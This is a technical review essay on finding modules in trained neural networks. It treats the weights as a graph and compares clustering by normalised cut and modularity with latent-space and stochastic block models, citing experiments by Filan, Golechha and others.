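# Latent-space network models and the search for modules in neural network weights

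## Neurons as a graph, and three meanings of "module"

Latent-space network models are statistical models that give each member of a network a hidden position. The positions of two members determine how likely they are to be linked. Closely related models use hidden groups or attributes instead of positions. Statisticians built most of these models for social networks, where the links are friendships or messages. A trained artificial neural network is also a network in this sense, with numerical weights as links. Researchers in interpretability (the study of how trained networks compute their outputs) have searched neural networks for modules, mostly with methods that look for densely connected groups. It is an open question whether latent models would find working parts that those methods miss.

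### From network to graph

A neural network consists of units, also called neurons, in layers. Each unit holds a number, its activation. The first layer holds the input, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the last layer holds the output, for instance a score for each possible label. Every unit in between takes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it, adds a constant of its own (the bias) and puts the total through a fixed activation function φ:

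activation = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for φ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Training adjusts the weights w and the biases b over many examples until the outputs are good. The trained weights are large tables of numbers that nobody chose by hand.

Turning these tables into a graph involves choices. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) makes every neuron a node, including the input pixels and the output scores. It joins neurons in adjacent layers by edges, and each edge's weight is the absolute value of the network weight between the two neurons. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, the nodes are channels (one channel is the output of one filter across the whole image), and an edge's weight is the sum of the absolute values in the slice of filter that links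 two channels. The resulting weight graph depends only on the network's weights, so building it doesn't require passing any data through the network.

In a plain layered network, edges run only between adjacent layers, so units in the same layer share no edges, even if they all do the same job.

This construction discards signs, biases and direction. Signs can distinguish neurons that do different jobs, as an example from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* shows. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero; in the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand survived. One of these models predicts whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark, mainly using two neurons. The first is positive on both kinds of opening mark, so it detects that a quotation has begun. The second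 is positive on the double mark and negative on the single one, so it tells the two apart. Without signs, both neurons would appear to have the same connections, and a method that groups units by their connections would treat them as alike.

Biases can matter even more, and the weight graph omits them. Suppose a ReLU unit has three inputs that range from 0 to 1, each with weight 1. With a bias of 0, it is active whenever any input is above 0. With a bias of −5, its total never exceeds −2, so it always outputs 0.

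Amer and Maul (2019) note in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* that neural networks are directed graphs, but that most researchers in the area treat them as undirected for simplicity and tractability. In a layered network, one could recover the direction of each edge from the layer numbers. A clustering algorithm that gets only a symmetric table of edge weights doesn't have those numbers, so it treats a unit that receives input from a group the same as a unit that sends output to that group.

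### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subgraph of a network that implements a particular behaviour. To test whether a proposed circuit does so, researchers use ablation, which means removing a unit's contribution and seeing what changes. The simplest way is to set the unit's activation to zero, but the unit may rarely take that value. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that such interventions can push a model into conditions unlike its training and produce odd behaviour. Gao and colleagues therefore froze each removed unit at its average activation over the training data.

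Their circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Each node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head (the part of a transformer that moves information between words), or a single channel that a layer reads from or writes to in the residual stream, the shared vector that connects the layers. Their diagrams keep the signs and biases. Across their tasks, the model still did the task when they ablated everything outside a circuit, so the circuit was sufficient, and performance collapsed when they ablated only the circuit, so it was also necessary. For the same performance, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models.

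A circuit is always defined for a task, which a person has usually chosen. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) depends less on that choice because it studies when a single weight matters across a whole body of text. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained this way, and that this is not true of ordinary dense models. A circuit also doesn't have to be isolated from the rest of the network. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them, even though the model's builders went to great lengths to make it tidy.

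### Dense modules, role groups and functional modules

Researchers use "module" for several different things, and the same word makes it easy to slide from one to another.

In a small town, five friends all know one another, which makes ten friendships. In a shop, three assistants serve the same four customers, which makes twelve edges between assistants and customers. The assistants do not serve one another, and neither do the customers. The friends are a dense module, a set with strong connections inside it and weak connections to everything else. The assistants are a role group, a set whose members have the same pattern of connections to others, whether or not they connect to each other. An algorithm that looks for dense modules in this town returns the five friends as one module and all seven people in the shop as another. It does not separate the assistants from the customers, because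 no edges connect the assistants to each other, even though one assistant could replace another without changing the pattern of service.

In *On Proximity and Structural Role-based Embeddings in Networks*, Rossi, Jin and colleagues (2019) call the two notions communities and roles, and criticise work on graph methods for repeatedly confusing them. The oldest definition of a role, structural equivalence, requires two nodes to connect to the rest of the network in identical ways, which almost never happens in real data. A much looser definition, regular equivalence, requires only that they have the same kinds of neighbours. In the example from *On the discovery of social roles in large scale social systems* (2015), two managers are equivalent if both connect to executives and to team members, even if they work with entirely different people. The statistical models that matter here mostly fall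 between these definitions. They put two nodes in the same group when both have the same chances of connecting to each of the groups.

A network is assortative if it has more connections within groups than between them, and disassortative if it has more between groups than within them. *Mixing patterns and individual differences in networks* (2018) gives romantic relationships as a disassortative example, since most are between people of different genders. A layered neural network is disassortative if the groups are its layers or parts of single layers, because its connections run only between layers.

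A functional module is a set of units that together carry out an identifiable computation, as interventions such as ablation show. Neither of the graph definitions implies this, and for dense modules there is direct evidence of the gap. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small networks from two blocks of 25 neurons each. Each block received an image of its own handwritten digit. The correct answer also depended on whether the two digits were both odd, both even or mixed, so, idealising a little, the blocks had to exchange a single bit. The experimenters varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the blocks that actually existed. With full connections inside each block, this fixes the standard modularity score Q (the share of edge weight inside groups minus the share expected by chance) at

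Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

with a maximum of 0.5 when the blocks are completely separate. By the usual standards a score above 0.4 is very modular. The blocks still showed only weak specialisation at that level, on all three of the measures that Béna and Goodman tried, one of which was ablation. Specialisation rose sharply only near the maximum. The formula makes this less surprising than it sounds: Q = 0.4 corresponds to p = 1/9, which is about 69 of the 625 possible connections, and 69 connections are plenty for one bit. The networks are toys, and the result may depend on that. But it does rule out any general inference from a high Q to separate functions.

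Results in larger networks are similar. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) added a term to the training objective that favours weights within clusters over weights between them. They then switched clusters on one at a time, with all the others at zero, to test whether each was sufficient for a class of inputs, and switched them off one at a time to test whether each was necessary. In an image classifier, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. But clusters in networks trained without the extra term specialised just as much, so the result doesn't show that dense modules specialise more. In the language models they tested, clusters hardly specialised with or without the term.

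Functional modules can also arise without any pressure towards dense connection. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) divided a layer of an image classifier into blocks and set all but the most active block to zero for each input, so that each block worked alone in its layer. The training objective rewarded a clear choice of block for each image and an even use of blocks overall. This objective did not constrain the weights or use the class labels. Images from related classes, such as different breeds of dog, went to the same block about three times as often as expected by chance, and accuracy stayed within roughly one percentage point of an ordinary network. Dense modules could still have formed in the weights as a by-product, but the method did not encourage them.

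There is much less corresponding evidence for role groups. Units with the same connections plausibly do the same work, but the example of the two quotation-mark neurons shows how easily units can appear to have the same connections just because of how someone drew the graph.

### Why look for modules at all

Modules are attractive because they could let people study a network one part at a time. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking a network into simpler parts, proposing what each part does, and then testing the proposals. Doing the first step badly undermines the other two. Filan and colleagues hope that, if a network has real modules, an engineer can inspect what each one does and combine the results into an understanding of the whole. *Modularity*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, makes a related argument for safety,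 that the more modular a system is, the better the chances of understanding its cognition in terms of high-level abstractions.

A thousand units have 499,500 pairs that might interact. If the units form twenty separate modules of fifty, there are only 24,500 pairs within modules and 190 pairs of modules to consider. This reduction holds only if the interactions between modules are few and simple, which is why so much work goes into measuring how separate modules are.

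Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. If so, one neuron may belong to several working parts, and putting every neuron in exactly one module could be wrong regardless of the clustering method. Some latent models let a node belong to several groups at once, which is one reason to take them seriously here.

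### Wiring and the flow of information

A deeper objection applies to every measure on the weight graph. People want a module to communicate mostly within itself and exchange little information with the rest of the network. Weights are the channels for that communication, but measuring them does not show how much information they carry. If this argument is right, no adequate measure of modularity exists yet.

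The silent unit with a bias of −5 is the simplest example, since it has heavy edges but supplies no information. Less extreme cases are common. Two units can have identical weights but be on for different fractions of the inputs. If the next layer depends only on whether a unit is on or off, a unit that is on for half of all inputs supplies one bit per input, and a unit that is on for one input in a hundred supplies about 0.08 bits.

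Many different sets of weights can compute the same function. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. The weight graph does change, because the unit's incoming edges become heavier and its outgoing edges lighter. Filan and colleagues faced this problem when they trained networks to have low normalised cuts, a score that falls when little of each group's edge weight leaves the group. Training could have improved the score by such rescaling without making the network any more modular in a real sense, so they reset the incoming weights of every hidden unit to a standard overall size after each training step. This is useful because it picks one graph out of infinitely many equivalent ones, but the edge weights still don't measure amounts of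 information.

The obvious remedy, measuring information directly from activations on data, is difficult because shared information is a poor guide to exchanged information. Two units that receive the same input will have correlated activations even if neither sends anything to the other. Subtracting what the common input explains does not help, because in a network without randomness the input determines every activation. It seems necessary to intervene, by setting one unit to values it would not have taken on that input and measuring how the other responds. Such measures are possible in principle, but someone still has to decide which values to set and how to compare partitions of different sizes, and the number of possible partitions is extremely large. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, wrote that defining and quantifying modularity "remains an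 open problem", and chose to look for clusters of units that function alike.

This objection shows that a score on the weight graph cannot define a functional module. The graph can still be evidence, since no information passes where there is no path, and weights have the practical advantage that they do not depend on a choice of data. But the objection applies fully to a latent model fitted to the weight graph, because the model starts from the same edges as a clustering algorithm.

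### What a latent model proposes

A latent model supposes that each node has a hidden property, such as a group, a position or a set of attributes, and that the hidden properties of two nodes determine the probability or expected strength of the edge between them. Fitting the model means finding the hidden properties that make the observed edges most probable. In the shop there are seven people, 21 pairs and 12 edges. If everyone belongs to a single group, the best guess is that each pair has an edge with probability 12/21, and the probability of seeing exactly the observed pattern is about six in ten million. If there are two hidden groups, with edges certain between them and impossible inside them, the probability is one. The model can find these groups without being told to look for assistants. *Mixture models and exploratory analysis in networks* presents this as its method's main advantage.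 The method finds the members of each group and the meaning of the groups together, so it detects assortative groups, disassortative groups and many other patterns. However, a model with enough hidden groups can fit any graph perfectly, including one with random edges, so a good fit proves little without some penalty or test for the extra freedom.

The case for using such models on trained networks is a chain of four premises:

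1. Functional modules leave a trace in the weights. This fails if the separation between functions lies mainly in biases, in activations or in the data.
2. Part of that trace is something other than dense connection. Otherwise clustering already finds whatever there is to find.
3. A latent model can fit that part, even though trained weights have signs, layers and arbitrary scales that the model's authors did not have in mind.
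4. The groups that come out of the fit correspond to functions, so that ablating a group disrupts one identifiable computation and leaves the others mostly alone.

The premises are largely independent, but it is easy to mistake success with one for success with the next. For example, a model could predict held-out weights very well, which would support the third premise, and still return groups that don't help anyone understand the network.

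## Clustering the weight graph by cuts and densities

Most methods for finding modules in trained weights cut the weight graph into groups with little edge weight between them. This requires a score for how good a partition is and an algorithm that finds partitions with good scores.

### Two scores for a partition

Write Aᵢⱼ for the edge weight between units i and j. The degree dᵢ of a unit is the sum of its edge weights, and the volume vol(X) of a group X is the sum of its members' degrees. W(X, rest) is the total weight of the edges that run from X to units outside it. For a partition into k groups X₁, …, Xₖ, the normalised cut, or n-cut, is

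n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ)

Each term is the share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group, so the total lies between 0 and k. Dividing the total by k gives the average share, which is easier to interpret. Without the division by volume, minimizing the total would usually split off one weakly connected unit. The division gives that unit a term of 1, the maximum, however light its edges are, because all of them leave it.

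Modularity, Q, compares the weight inside groups with what chance would put there:

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − dᵢdⱼ/2m) · [i and j are in the same group]

Here 2m is the sum of all degrees, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The term dᵢdⱼ/2m is the expected weight between i and j if the ends of edges were paired at random and every unit kept its degree. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) applies this weighted form to recurrent networks, in which units of the same layer do connect to one another.

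The two scores are close relatives. If all k groups have the same volume, then

Q = 1 − 1/k − (n-cut)/k

so for a fixed number of equally heavy groups they rank partitions identically. They come apart when the number of groups varies. A single group that contains everything has an n-cut of 0, the best possible, and a Q of 0, which is no better than chance. Anyone who uses n-cut therefore has to fix k beforehand.

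Both scores, as written, need nonnegative edge weights, which is why the weight graph uses absolute values. Q can be extended to keep signs and direction. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) computes one Q from the positive weights and another from the negative weights, then subtracts the second from the first. A group whose members strongly inhibit one another then scores badly, though it would score very well with absolute weights. This penalty is debatable, since units that compete to represent the same thing arguably belong together.

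### Spectral clustering, step by step

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so in practice people solve an easier problem and round the answer. Filan and colleagues used the standard method, normalised spectral clustering:

1. Build the symmetric table A from the absolute values of the weights, leaving out units that have lost all their weights.
2. Put the degrees dᵢ on the diagonal of an otherwise empty table D.
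3. Compute the Laplacian L = D − A, and normalise it to D⁻¹L.
4. Find the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives one number to every unit, so every unit now has k coordinates.
5. Group the units by these coordinates with k-means, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearest of k centres and moving each centre to the mean of its points.

The fourth step does most of the work. If u is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then for every unit i

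(1 − λ) · uᵢ = the average of uⱼ over i's neighbours, weighted by Aᵢⱼ

When λ is close to 0, each unit's number nearly equals the average of its neighbours' numbers. The numbers can then differ much only across light edges, which are the ones we would want to cut. If the graph consists of k disconnected pieces, it has k eigenvectors with λ = 0. Units in the same piece then get identical coordinates, so k-means can easily separate the pieces.

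In less extreme cases, the rounding can miss the partition with the lowest n-cut. The n-cut of the partition it produces is an upper bound on the graph's minimum, and nobody knows how far above the minimum it is.

The method does find modules when they are clearly present. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) trained networks on a task whose outputs depended on separate inputs, with a penalty modelled on the noise in biological neurons. When the modelled noise grew with a neuron's activation, the weights separated into blocks, and k-means on four eigenvectors put them in order. The number of modules was set by the largest jump between successive eigenvalues. Filan and colleagues instead used k = 12 throughout their main experiments and checked some other values.

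### Trained networks against their shuffles

Filan and colleagues' basic network had four hidden layers of 256 units and classified small images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). After ordinary training, they pruned the network by gradually setting weights to zero until 90% of them were gone. Before training, n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4 out of 12. For digits, the average n-cut was 10.02 after training and 8.88 after pruning. They call such a fall an increase in absolute clusterability.

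But deleting nine tenths of a graph's edges at random also makes it easier to cut. To test whether training had arranged the weights in a particular way, the researchers shuffled the entries of each layer's weight matrix, rebuilt the graph, clustered it again and computed the new n-cut, repeating this 50 times per network. A network is relatively clusterable if its n-cut is low compared with those of its own shuffles, and an n-cut lower than all 50 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02.

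The table gives some of the results, and its first five rows are averages over five networks. "Share leaving" is n-cut divided by 12. Dropout sets random activations to zero at each training step, and L1 regularisation penalises the absolute size of the weights.

| Network | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Share leaving | Share leaving in shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, not pruned | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% | 85% |
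| Digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% | 77% |
| Digits, dropout and pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% | 77% |
| Digits, L1 and pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 84% | 23% |
| Digits, small convolutional, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 87% | 84% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% | 68% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% | 35% |
| ImageNet, Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24% | 24% |

Every fully connected digit network without L1 or L2 regularisation (L2 penalises squared weights) clustered better than all its shuffles, as did the clothing networks. The differences are reliable but small. With twelve equally heavy groups and no structure, about 8% of the weight would stay inside groups. The pruned digit networks keep 26% inside, and their shuffles keep about 23%, so most of the excess over 8% comes from sparsity and from the clustering algorithm finding chance groupings. The way training arranged the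 weights adds two or three percentage points, or seven to eight with dropout.

The shuffle test holds fixed the size of each layer and its full distribution of weights, including the number of zeros. Unlike the chance term in Q, it does not hold fixed the degrees of individual units. A network in which a few units have much heavier weights than the others would therefore differ from its shuffles even if it had no modules, and it could be either more clusterable or less clusterable than they are. Filan and colleagues also ran a stricter test on some representative networks, shuffling only the nonzero weights so that the pattern of surviving connections stayed the same. The trained networks were still more clusterable than their shuffles, so their clusterability depends on the sizes of the surviving weights as well as their positions.

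At k = 2 the effect disappeared, and no digit or clothing network was significantly more clusterable than its shuffles. The algorithm was probably recovering the known order of the layers by cutting the network by depth, with the input and the first hidden layer on one side and everything else on the other. If the surviving weights had the same average size in every layer, this cut would score about 0.34, and the measured n-cuts were between 0.31 and 0.33. Shuffling within layers cannot change the score of such a cut, because the total weight between two layers stays the same.

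In some networks trained with L2 regularisation, the algorithm found tiny groups of neurons with almost no connection to the rest of the network. These networks had n-cuts near zero, which would ordinarily indicate nearly perfect modules. Dividing by volume protects against cutting off a weakly connected unit, but a group with no outgoing weight scores 0 however small it is, and eleven such groups plus one huge remainder score almost 0 in total. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero. That is reasonable for describing the bulk of the network, although it means selecting networks by their n-cut.

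This probably also explains the strange L1 row in the table. After L1 training and pruning, the few weights that matter seem to lie on a shared set of units. Shuffling scatters them across the whole layer, which breaks the graph into fragments. The trained network looks remarkably unclusterable by comparison, mainly because the shuffled graphs split easily into these fragments, which aren't useful clusters.

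### Where the clusters come from

Filan and colleagues tested whether the training algorithm produces clusterability whatever the data, by training networks on images of pure noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning their n-cuts were about the same as those of their shuffled versions (9.34 against 9.33). With 3,000 images, networks without dropout memorised every label, and all ten had lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions (8.75 against 9.15). So clusterability comes with learning, not with training alone.

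This result is less encouraging for interpretability than it may seem, because networks that memorised noise, a task with no obvious subtasks, were about as clusterable as those that classified digits. Relative clusterability evidently doesn't require a meaningful division of labour.

Filan and colleagues looked for a link between the task and the clustering. Their "halves" datasets put two narrowed images side by side. In one version, both halves show the same class, and that class is the answer. In the other, the halves are independent and the answer is the sum of their class numbers modulo 10, so a network could usefully process the halves separately and combine the results at the end. For pruned digit networks, the gap between the n-cut of a network and those of its shuffles was 0.11 in the first version and 0.72 in the second. For clothing, the gaps were 0.35 and 0.41, and the absolute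 n-cut was slightly higher in the second version. These results, mainly those for digits, give some support to the idea that separable tasks produce separable weights.

A related prediction failed. If different regions of a network specialise in different kinds of input, then training on a mixture of two datasets should produce lower n-cuts than training on either alone. Instead, networks trained on a mixture of digits and images of vertical lines had n-cuts between those of networks trained on only one of the two.

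Convolutional networks were less consistent. Small ones were not relatively clusterable after pruning, and the pruned digit networks were on average less clusterable than their shuffles. A mid-sized VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, was reliably clusterable only with both dropout and pruning. The six larger networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, all had lower n-cuts than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but for ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 the difference was only around 1%. Inception-V3 had by far the lowest n-cut, but its shuffles had nearly the same n-cut, so its separation comes almost entirely from the branches its designers built in.

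An earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), included fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, which reached only about 42% accuracy. Of the ten trained without dropout, five were less clusterable than every one of their shuffles. The paper describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", which seems right, though its title may give a different impression.

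### Whether the clusters do anything

A cluster in the weights is interesting mainly if it performs a function. The 2020 paper made a first attempt to test this by switching off the part of a cluster within a single layer and measuring the loss of accuracy. It didn't switch off whole clusters because that removes so much of the network that damage is certain. It compared each loss with the losses from switching off 100 random sets of the same number of neurons in the same layer. In a clothing classifier, some clusters mattered clearly more than random sets, but many were too small to count or made little practical difference.

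Casper, Hod and colleagues, the six researchers behind the 2021 study, then developed this into a systematic test in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They studied clusterability together with local specialisation, meaning that parts of a network perform comprehensible subtasks. Because a computer cannot directly score comprehensibility, they used two proxies, importance and coherence. Importance is how much accuracy falls when the cluster is switched off. Coherence is how consistently the cluster's neurons are associated with particular input features or classes. One measure of coherence is how unevenly the loss of accuracy is spread across classes. Another is how strongly the whole cluster responds to an image generated to excite it as much as possible.

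As before, the team compared the parts of clusters that lie within a single layer with random sets of the same size. For each measure, they computed an average effect that equals 1 if clusters are no different from random sets, and a pooled statistic that is high if unusually many clusters are extreme.

The team measured importance by switching clusters off. In every network they tested this way, the pooled statistic for importance was significantly high for the weight-based clusters. The average effect varied, at 1.12 for the digit network and 1.21 for VGG-16 on ImageNet, but 0.93 for ResNet-18 and 0.68 for the VGG network on CIFAR-10. Clustering therefore finds important groups more often than chance would, although in some networks the typical cluster matters less than a random set of neurons. This makes it a fair way to screen for groups worth studying further, but a poor way to divide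 up a whole network.

The results for classes were mostly negative. Removing a cluster spread the damage more evenly over the classes, on average, than removing random neurons did, with effects from 0.41 to 0.96. The results for coherence with respect to input features were better, but the average effects were modest, at 1.04 and 1.06 for the two VGG networks on ImageNet and about 1.00 for digits. For the VGG network on CIFAR-10, the effect was 0.87, whereas clusters based on correlated activations scored 1.33. The clearest result came from the halves task, where almost all first-layer clusters responded mainly to one half of the image.

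Clusters may look coherent merely because their neurons are redundant. Clustering will tend to group neurons that are near copies of each other, with similar weights, and such a group will look coherent without doing anything complex. Dropout and L2 regularisation should both encourage redundancy, so the best evidence offered against this explanation comes from VGG networks trained without them. On importance, weight-based clusters in these networks scored 1.03, against 0.68 in the regularised ones. This counts against redundancy as the full explanation, but redundancy may still contribute.

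### Most weights still cross between clusters

Later work can sound like a contradiction of all this. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, call pretrained models "highly unclusterable". An extended study followed in February 2025, with a partly different team. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, measured clusterability one weight matrix at a time. They divided both the input units and the output units of a layer into k clusters, paired each input cluster with an output cluster, and computed

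C = (sum of squared weights within paired clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

C is 1 if no weight crosses between pairs, and about 1/k for equal clusters chosen without looking at the weights. Squaring the weights makes a few heavy crossing weights count for more than many light ones. The clustering method adapts the spectral method to a single matrix by using singular vectors instead of eigenvectors. Cutting by depth is impossible here because there is only one layer of weights.

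In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the best C they reported for two clusters was 0.6, against 0.5 by chance. Pythia-70m, a small language model, also had a C of 0.6. This means 40 per cent of the squared weight crossed between the two halves, and they reasonably concluded that nobody could study the halves separately.

Some of the language-model scores for larger k should carry less weight. With four clusters, the reported C was 0.24, slightly below the chance level of 0.25. The best pairing of input clusters with output clusters can never score below 1/k, because C averages exactly 1/k over all possible pairings. The clusters were evidently not in their best pairing, so 0.24 understates how separable the layer is. The two-cluster result doesn't have this problem, because the only other pairing would score lower, at 0.4.

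The two groups mostly disagree about what to compare a network with. Filan and colleagues asked whether a trained network is easier to cut than the same weights in random order, and for many networks it is. Golechha and colleagues asked whether the pieces are separate enough to study alone, and they aren't. A network can easily do better than every shuffled version and still be badly entangled. In the pruned digit networks, about three quarters of an average cluster's edge weight goes to other clusters. A C of 0.6 also doesn't show that a network would fail a shuffle test. The baseline of 0.5 is for arbitrary clusters, and spectral clustering would find a somewhat better partition even in a shuffled matrix. Putting the pruned digit networks' n-cut into the formula for equally heavy groups gives a Q of about 0.18, far below the 0.4 that people usually call very modular.

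The absolute number matters more to someone who wants to split a network into parts. The relative number matters for science because it shows that learning has some effect on how the weights are arranged.

The tasks in these experiments do not force networks to become entangled. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags before training, then strengthened the initial weights between neurons with the same tag and weakened the others. After normal training and pruning, the n-cut for digits was 5.75 instead of 8.88, and accuracy was the same to within 0.1 percentage points. The method had much less effect in convolutional networks. Golechha and colleagues rewarded high C directly during training, with the clusters fixed in advance as arbitrary blocks of equal size. Two passes of further training raised Pythia-70m's C for four clusters from 0.24 to 0.97. A small transformer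 learned addition modulo a prime perfectly with every component completely separated. Ordinary training therefore seems to leave networks entangled because nothing in it discourages entanglement.

The separation was less useful than hoped. The February version of the paper presented specialised clusters as a benefit of separation, but Golechha and colleagues dropped that claim in the July 2025 revision, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, which contains the comparison with ordinary networks described earlier. A version of the language model Gemma trained for separation also performed worse on a set of chemistry questions.

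Smaller circuits were the benefit that held up. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues automatically removed as many connections as they could while the network still recognised the class, then counted the remaining parameters. Circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61% more parameters than those in the clustered one. They attribute this to a reorganisation of the circuits, since the weights between clusters are a tiny part of the network. But the sizes of the layers may explain it instead. About 97% of this network's parameters are in a single layer that feeds 64 units, and the clustered layers come after it. If a class needs only one cluster of 16 of those units, the pruning procedure can discard three quarters of the large layer. A smaller circuit is still easier to study, but it could be smaller without any cluster having a more identifiable function than before.

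### What a good score rewards

N-cut, Q and C all improve when more weight falls inside groups, so dense modules score better by definition. In the small town with five friends and a shop, treating the shop as one module gives a Q of 0.50 and an n-cut of 0. Separating the assistants from the customers lowers Q to 0.10 and raises the n-cut to 2 out of a possible 3, so a search that improves either score will never make that split.

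In a layered network, units in the same layer have no edges between them, so a group within one layer gets the worst possible term in the n-cut. A good cluster therefore has to span adjacent layers and combine units with the units they send to. The ablation tests used slices of such clusters, each confined to one layer. The units in a slice do not connect to one another but connect to the same partners in the layers above and below, so a slice is closer to a role group than to a dense module.

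Spectral clustering can even keep together units that have exactly the same role. If two units in the same layer have equal or proportional edge weights, the weighted averages of their neighbours' coordinates are equal, so the eigenvector equation gives the two units identical coordinates unless λ = 1. But the method cannot represent a role whose units connect to units in other clusters. If a set of units takes its input from one dense module and sends its output to another, the partition has to assign these units to either module or to a cluster of their own, which gets the worst possible score.

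## Block models and groups defined by shared connection patterns

A stochastic block model (SBM) describes each group only by how its members connect to every group, including their own, so it can represent a group whose members connect to other groups rather than to each other. *Mixture Models and Networks* (2020) traces the idea to White and colleagues, who sorted the members of social networks into blocks without using probabilities. The stochastic version adds probabilities, so it can measure how well a set of groups explains a graph.

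### The model and its likelihood

Each unit i has a hidden label gᵢ, which is one of k groups. A table p with k rows and k columns holds the probability of an edge for every pair of groups. Given the labels, edges arise independently, so the probability of the whole graph is a product over pairs of units:

P(A | g, p) = ∏ p^Aᵢⱼ · (1 − p)^(1 − Aᵢⱼ), with p taken at row gᵢ and column gⱼ

Aᵢⱼ is 1 if there is an edge between nodes i and j and 0 otherwise. The labels are hard to find, but once they are fixed, the best value of each entry of p is the number of edges between the two groups divided by the number of node pairs that could have an edge.

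The model does not favour large entries on the diagonal of p. The groups are dense modules if these entries are large, and pure role groups if they are zero, as with the shop's assistants and customers. *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks* (Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of predators in a food web, which form a group because they eat similar prey, not because they eat each other.

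### Inferring the labels

Expectation-maximisation is the textbook approach:

1. Guess the share of units in each group and the table p, with a little randomness, because perfectly symmetric guesses never improve.
2. Compute the probability that each unit belongs to each group, given the graph and the current guesses.
3. Set each group's share to its average membership, and each entry of p to the expected number of edges between the two groups divided by the number of possible ones.
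4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 2 is hard to compute exactly because the right label for a unit depends on the labels of its partners, which are also unknown. The exact calculation therefore sums over every possible labelling, and there are about 95 trillion labellings for just 20 units and five groups.

Variational methods approximate the joint distribution of all the labels as closely as they can using a separate distribution for each unit. Sampling methods (Markov chain Monte Carlo) repeatedly propose moving units to other groups and accept or reject each move at random, with the odds set so that, in the long run, partitions appear in proportion to their probability. Sampling is slower, but it also shows whether several quite different partitions explain the graph about equally well. Decelle and colleagues use belief propagation, which passes estimates of the labels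 along the edges. It works best on sparse graphs with few short loops, so it suits a heavily pruned network much better than one where every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. All three methods can get stuck in a poor solution, so researchers usually run them several times and keep the best result.

*Mixture models and exploratory analysis in networks* avoids the difficulty in step 2 by changing the model. Each group r has a preference θᵣⱼ for every individual node j, which is the probability that an edge from the group lands on j. The labels of the partners then no longer matter, and the membership probabilities are exact:

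qᵢᵣ = πᵣ ∏ⱼ θᵣⱼ^Aᵢⱼ / (the same expression summed over all groups)

where πᵣ is the group's share of the units. Watanabe and colleagues later fitted a model of this kind to trained networks. On a network of 112 common adjectives and nouns from *David Copperfield*, with edges between words that appear side by side, the method put 89% of the words in the right class. The same code, unchanged, split a karate club into its two real factions, which are ordinary dense modules.

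A harder test used 100 nodes in four groups, with random edges among them. The groups differed only in which four of eight other "keystone" nodes their members linked to. A standard community-detection method mixed the groups up, but the likelihood fit recovered almost all of them. The likelihood fit also spread each keystone evenly over the four groups, which the paper presents as the discovery of a fifth class. That seems too generous, because the keystones have no outgoing edges, so the product in the formula is empty and qᵢᵣ equals πᵣ whatever the keystones' role is. *Detecting groups of similar components in complex networks* (2008) shows that the directed method fails for this reason whenever a group has no outgoing links. The output layer of a neural network is such a group, so a fit to directed weights has to use incoming edges as well.

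### Variants for a weight graph

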